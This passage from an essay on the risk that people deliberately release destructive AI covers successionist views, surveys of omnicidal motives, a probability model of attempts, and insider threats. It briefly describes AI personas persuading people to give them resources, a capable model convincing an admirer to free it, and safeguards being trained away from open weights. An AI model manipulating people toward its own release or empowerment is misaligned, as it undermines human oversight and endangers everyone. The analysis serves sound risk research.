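Alexander's other objection applies even if the successors have every quality we could want. He imagines a fleet of conscious, advanced aliens, full of hopes and dreams, coming to kill us and take our resources, and expects that even Page would want to fight them off. Calling this bigotry would be as odd as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The aliens would be violating people's basic rights, and their willingness to do so suggests that they are less superior than they think. Sutton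 could agree, since he wants any change to be voluntary, but he would then have to take back his answer to Price. A strict total utilitarian could agree only by arguing that violence usually has bad consequences.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the researcher Jan Kulveit, is mainly about why such ideas spread. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves this conflict by making their work heroic. It also makes the prospect of becoming obsolete less sad. This explanation is plausible, but as Kulveit acknowledges, it doesn't show whether successionism is true. One could similarly explain some people's belief in AI catastrophe by saying that they enjoy feeling they know something important.

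Kulveit's direct arguments, in an appendix, are more useful. He argues that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that whatever succession we are likely to get will be good. Sutton's argument has this problem. Kulveit also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice succession would require force or trickery.

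Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the term. Many people in Silicon Valley reject the idea of separate AIs displacing us, but want humans to become posthuman by uploading their minds or merging with machines. Torres calls this pro-extinctionism too, arguing that posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans around. Torres's examples include Altman, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The case against Amodei is thin, because Torres infers his position from a statement that uploaded minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits.

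The distinction matters for deliberate release, though. Releasing a destructive agent would ruin the plans of someone who hopes to upload their mind or merge with an AI, because they have to be alive when the technology arrives and need an AI that will cooperate.

### Whether this is a motive for deliberate release

Hendrycks and colleagues quote Sutton and Page when listing who might release a destructive AI. There are at least four attitudes to distinguish here, and the public statements are much better evidence for some than for others.

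- **Predicting succession.** Musk's 2014 post does this and nothing more, with regret.
- **Accepting it.** Sutton's "it would be OK" belongs here, as does the company researcher who said he was fine with nobody surviving.
- **Preferring it.** Faggella prefers it, provided that the successor is worthy. Sutton comes close when he talks about pride and adventure. So does Verdon, who has called staying "anchored to the human form" counterproductive. Page belongs here if the stories about him are accurate.
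- **Acting to bring it about without people's consent.** None of the named speakers has said that they would do this, and Sutton says he is against imposing change on people. The biologist who wanted to take an AI off the leash came nearest, but he was describing a hope over drinks.

A company that builds a powerful model and keeps control of it has not released it, though it may be fair to complain that everyone who builds AI as fast as possible is already acting without humanity's consent.

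Only a particular kind of AI would count as a worthy successor. ChaosGPT would not have qualified even if it had succeeded, and neither would an agent that killed everyone and then did nothing interesting. Faggella should strongly oppose releasing such an agent, because a ruined civilization can't build anything better. So should a utilitarian who hopes for a galaxy full of happy AIs. Their interests here are directly opposed to those of an omnicidal actor, who would be satisfied with a ruined civilization.

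Successionists could still make a catastrophe more likely in two ways. The first is by opposing safeguards. Sutton objects to safety requirements and limits on computing power. If governments took his advice, it would be easier for anyone to get a dangerous agent, including people whose aims he would find appalling.

The second is that someone might free an AI they admire. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in charge of society, and utilitarians who think this is a terrible mistake release AIs able to take over. Its closest thing to a real example is the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". But he argued for this openly, which is much better than doing it in secret. The commentary also cites the ties many people at AI companies have to the effective altruism movement. This is weak evidence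 of what any of them would do, and AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction.

The scenario is most worrying if the person is wrong to think the AI is a worthy successor to humanity. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, a model that few would want running the future, have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A more capable model might convince an admirer that it was a worthy successor even if it was not. The admirer would also need access to the model to release it, so an employee of an AI company is a more plausible culprit than a philosopher.

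The one case of an employee in trouble over such views is that of Michael Druggan, who worked at Musk's company xAI. In 2025, shortly after expressing accelerationist opinions on X, he announced that he no longer worked there because of things he had posted about his "stance on AI philosophy". AI Frontiers, which reported this, doesn't quote the posts or give the company's side. Nothing in its account suggests that he tried to release anything. AI Frontiers reasonably infers that other employees with similar opinions may now keep quiet about them.

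## How common these motives are

David Althaus, who has written about the danger of malevolent people in power, told a reader that he knew of no quantitative estimates of the number of omnicidal actors. He was more interested in people who would make the long-term future worse if they gained influence, because he thought there were plausibly many more of them. He pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao would not have wanted to destroy the world.

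The available surveys measure traits, moods and expectations related to wanting everyone dead, but their figures are almost certainly far too high to use as estimates of how many people want that.

### Psychopathy

Hendrycks and colleagues' figure of around 3 percent covers psychopaths and sociopaths together. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and found a psychopathy rate of 4.5 percent. But the rate was only 1.2 percent when researchers used the PCL-R, the standard clinical checklist, which scores people from 0 to 40 based on an interview and their records. Several of the other studies used self-report questionnaires.

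Results for particular groups vary even more. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites earlier studies with figures of 6, 12 and 21 percent. Much of the research suggests that psychopathy differs from normal personality only in degree, in which case the percentage depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. On this evidence, 3 percent is a reasonable figure for psychopathy.

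Psychopathy is a poor predictor of omnicidal intent. Its typical traits are a lack of remorse, shallow emotions, deceitfulness and extreme self-centeredness, and many people who have them never commit a crime. Self-centered people usually want to stay alive, so most psychopaths would fail the first of Torres's two conditions. They also tend to hurt others in order to get something, and killing everyone would gain them nothing. Psychopathy might still make someone who already wanted everyone dead for another reason more likely to try, because it would remove some of their inhibitions.

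### The need for chaos

A more relevant set of surveys measures the "need for chaos", a term the political scientists Kevin Arceneaux, Michael Bang Petersen and their colleagues use for a wish to destroy the established order and begin again. Respondents say how far they agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground".

An early version of the research on chaos-seekers surveyed 5,157 people in the United States and 1,336 in Denmark. Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory* reports that 40 percent did not disagree with a statement about political and social institutions that ended "just let them all burn". Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports that about 15 percent of Americans gravitate toward chaos, and PsyPost (2022) quotes the researchers discussing a figure of 20 percent.

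"Did not disagree" is a weak standard because it includes anyone who chose a neutral answer. Most people also score very low on the scale. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) note in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* that the most common score on the original seven-item English version was the lowest one possible. The share of people with a "high" need for chaos therefore depends a good deal on how much agreement counts as high.

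The scale also mixes two motives: enjoying destruction and wanting chaos so as to rebuild. Bertrams and Krispenz found that these were separate but closely related factors in their sample of 817 German speakers. Arceneaux and his colleagues told PsyPost that a considerable fraction of their 20 percent did not want destruction for its own sake and imagined rebuilding institutions without violence.

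One item comes much closer to omnicide than the others. In a survey that its designers describe in Asia Times (2025), the polling company YouGov asked 1,600 Americans in early 2025 whether they fantasize about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Even someone who agrees strongly is imagining survivors, as Asahara did, and a disaster that nobody causes. The item measures a fantasy about mass death, not willingness to cause it.

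People don't always mean their answers. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and the scale's designers later added two reversed items about upholding order to allow for this. Others answer carelessly or as a joke. The answers still carry some information, because Bertrams and Krispenz found that people with a higher need for chaos were also more likely to justify political violence and to say they would break the law or use violence for a political cause.

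Surveys of this kind, however, cannot detect very rare motives. Suppose that one person in 10 million wants everyone dead. Only about one in 6,000 surveys of 1,600 people would include such a person. If 1 percent of respondents were joking, each survey would include 16 people who falsely claimed to want this. Better wording might reduce the number of joke answers, but hardly by enough to make the real cases detectable.

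### What people think about the end of the world

Far more people believe an apocalypse is approaching than plausibly want one. VICE's *Americans Are Strangely Into the Apocalypse* cites polls in which 29 to 39 percent of Americans held this belief, and describes a newer questionnaire that has separate questions on whether people find the prospect terrifying or welcome. The social psychologist Matthew Billet, who worked on that research, told the German broadcaster DW that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilization or a transformation that leads to utopia. So a believer who welcomes the end may well be looking forward to an event that most people would survive.

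Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked more directly about extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), which surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants generally thought humanity should prevent its own extinction. However, they did not tend to think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone but allowed recovery.

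For the second result, participants compared the gap between no catastrophe and a near-extinction with the gap between a near-extinction and the death of everyone. Many thought the first gap was bigger because they focused on the people who would die. People who reason this way are upset about billions of deaths, not indifferent to them, which is close to the opposite of what an omnicidal actor feels. When the researchers told people that survival would lead to a very good future, more of them judged extinction uniquely bad.

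### How many AI researchers accept succession

The most widely repeated estimates of how common successionism is come from Andrew Critch, co-author of the taxonomy of omnicidal futures. According to AI Frontiers, Critch thinks about 5 percent of AI professionals believe that AI will be fitter to survive than humans, and that we should embrace this and go extinct as most species do. He thinks about 10 percent are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better for the change.

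These figures are impressions. In a similar estimate of his own, Critch wrote that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, seem to feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on talking to hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. If the 5 and 10 percent groups don't overlap, they total 15 percent, which is above the top of his range. The estimates could still be consistent, because their wording differs and one person could hold both views, but the gap shows how rough they are.

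Critch's hundreds of conversations are some evidence, and he has probably heard franker opinions than a pollster would, but they are not a random sample. He is well known for working on extinction, so people with strong views on the subject may seek him out, and remarks made to provoke an argument are easy to remember. His idea of successionism is also broad enough to include people who are angry at humanity, put their own projects first, or have fallen in love with an AI. He worries mainly that such people will let the economy gradually stop serving human needs, which would not require anyone to release a destructive agent.

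AI Frontiers infers too much from the difference between the two estimates. It treats the 10 percent as utilitarians and the 5 percent as accelerationists, and gives the ratio as one reason utilitarians are the greater danger. But someone can think AIs will be morally superior without being a utilitarian, and the difference between two guesses by the same person is weak evidence.

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but does not speak for it, has a different impression. In the *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted by Slashdot, he says that AI researchers often complain about people's bias toward their own species when they get together, but he thinks few of them believe that humans should get out of the way. But Landymore quotes him as saying that those few "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier and Critch could be describing the same conversations,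 since people enjoy discussing outrageous ideas and it is hard for a listener to tell who means it.

Proper surveys of AI researchers don't measure how common these motives are. The largest, by Katja Grace and colleagues, had 2,778 respondents in 2023. On one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The median happens to match one of Critch's figures, but it is the chance a typical researcher gives to a disaster, while Critch's figure is the share of researchers who wouldn't mind one.

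Comparing that survey with another gives some idea of how much the sample can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the mean answer before the event began was 50.5 percent. The study attributes the difference partly to who chooses to attend such events, though its wording was slightly different and AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. Critch's colleagues may be no more typical of the field than that audience was. Putting his two statements to a random sample of AI researchers in an anonymous survey would be cheap and would resolve much of the uncertainty.

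### Why rarity may not be enough

Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that even if omnicidal actors are extremely rare, we might not be safe. Any large population will include some actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly, a group he calls the "apocalyptic residual". As in Bengio's argument, only a lack of means holds them back, so if some discovery made mass destruction cheap and easy, even a tiny residual would be enough to cause it.

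The physician John Sotos modeled this for engineered diseases in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations*. In his model, *E* people each have the means to end civilization, and each has a small probability *P* of using it in a given year. The chance that somebody does so in that year is roughly *E* times *P* when this product is small, and civilization lasts about 1/(*EP*) years on average. With a million people and a probability of one in 100 million each, that average is about a century. Sotos concluded that our civilization might have only decades or centuries left, even on optimistic assumptions about how people behave.

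To apply this to deliberate release, it helps to separate the motive from the act. Let *N* be the number of people with the means to release a destructive agent, *p* the share of them who want to, and *q* the share of those who go through with it over some period. If they act independently, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one attempt becomes

1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in 10 million and *q* is one in ten, each person has a one in 100 million chance of making an attempt. These values of *p* and *q* are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. If a million people have the means, the chance of at least one attempt is about 1 percent. With 100 million people it is 63 percent, and with a billion it is 99.995 percent, because we would expect about ten attempts.

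The chance that someone will try depends as much on *p* as on how many people have a capable agent, so an attempt isn't certain even if everybody has one. If the true share is one in 10 billion rather than one in 10 million, the chance with a billion people is about 10 percent. None of the surveys above is precise enough to distinguish between these two shares.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Ideologies spread and attackers copy each other, so attempts would probably come in clusters. For the same average number of attempts, clustering raises both the chance of none at all and the chance of many at once.

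An attempt can also fail. If each attempt has a probability *s* of causing a catastrophe, *pq* in the formula becomes *pqs*. If *s* is one in a thousand, a billion people with the means would produce about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, even though an attempt would be almost certain. ChaosGPT was arguably an attempt, if its user was serious, and its *s* was effectively zero.

Attempts are even less independent here. If ten people release the same model with the same instructions, whatever stops one copy will probably stop the others, and if one copy can succeed, the next probably can too. So the main uncertainty is what the model can do and how good the defenses are, more than how many people try.

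### Skill and intent

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that mass destruction has required both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. If so, *p* may have been especially low among people with the means. Someone who could make a biological weapon has probably spent years in training and has a stable, disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill at random usually has none of these. Amodei fears that AI will end this correlation by giving people who want to kill at random the skills to make such weapons.

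The pattern has exceptions. Kaczynski had been a mathematics professor, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefense researcher, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. But neither man tried to kill everyone, and it is hard to name many others like them.

If Amodei is right, spreading the means more widely raises *N* and may raise *p* too, because the newcomers no longer have to go through the long training that filtered out most violent people. A projection that keeps *p* fixed while *N* grows could therefore be too optimistic. The problem could be worse with deliberate release, because giving an agent a goal takes much less skill than carrying out its instructions in a laboratory.

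Developers can reduce *N* by guarding access. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for them and close accounts, so *N* counts only the people who can get around these safeguards. That protection mostly disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and train the refusals away. *N* would therefore in effect depend on the least careful developer of a sufficiently dangerous model.

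Defenders will have AI too, and usually more of it. Companies and governments can use it to find security holes, spot rogue agents and shut them down, which would lower *s*. I think this is the most hopeful reply when an agent has to break into computers to survive. It is weaker for biological attacks, because a disease can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine.

Finally, the filter may remain even if training is no longer necessary. Carrying out a plan over months still takes patience and self-control, which people overcome by rage or despair often lack. A capable agent would remove much of the need for patience, so this protection would be weaker against someone who releases an agent and walks away than against attacks that still require hands-on work by a person.

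### Insiders

All these replies assume an outside attacker. An employee at a leading AI company may have access to unreleased models and might know how to switch off their safeguards. A model that can do serious damage will probably exist inside a company well before anyone outside can use it.

A small group of insiders could account for most of the risk. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that any of the million outsiders from the earlier example makes an attempt, and a one in a thousand chance that an attempt succeeds. The overall risk from outsiders is then about one in 100,000. Now suppose there are 2,000 insiders, that 5 percent of them accept human extinction, and that each of those 100 people has a one in 100,000 chance of ever acting on it. The chance of an attempt is then about one in a thousand. If an insider's better model and access raise the chance of success to one in ten,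 the overall risk from insiders is about one in 10,000, ten times the risk from outsiders. I made up all of these inputs except the 5 percent, which is Critch's guess, so the comparison shows only that a small group can pose most of the risk.

AI Frontiers calls utilitarianism in AI companies a "severe insider threat" and suggests that the US government might eventually block the influence of people who hold such views. The same arithmetic is a good argument against screening employees for their beliefs, because almost certainly none of the 100 people in the example who accept extinction would act on that view. Screening would also miss employees who have other motives or have learned to keep quiet.

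It makes more sense to control what people can do. If nobody can copy a model's weights or remove its safeguards alone, anyone who wants to release the model has to persuade a colleague, whatever their motive. Insiders are also few, and their employer knows who they are, so they are much easier to monitor than a million strangers. Monitoring is harder in the case Lanier describes, where the believer is senior enough to decide who does the monitoring.
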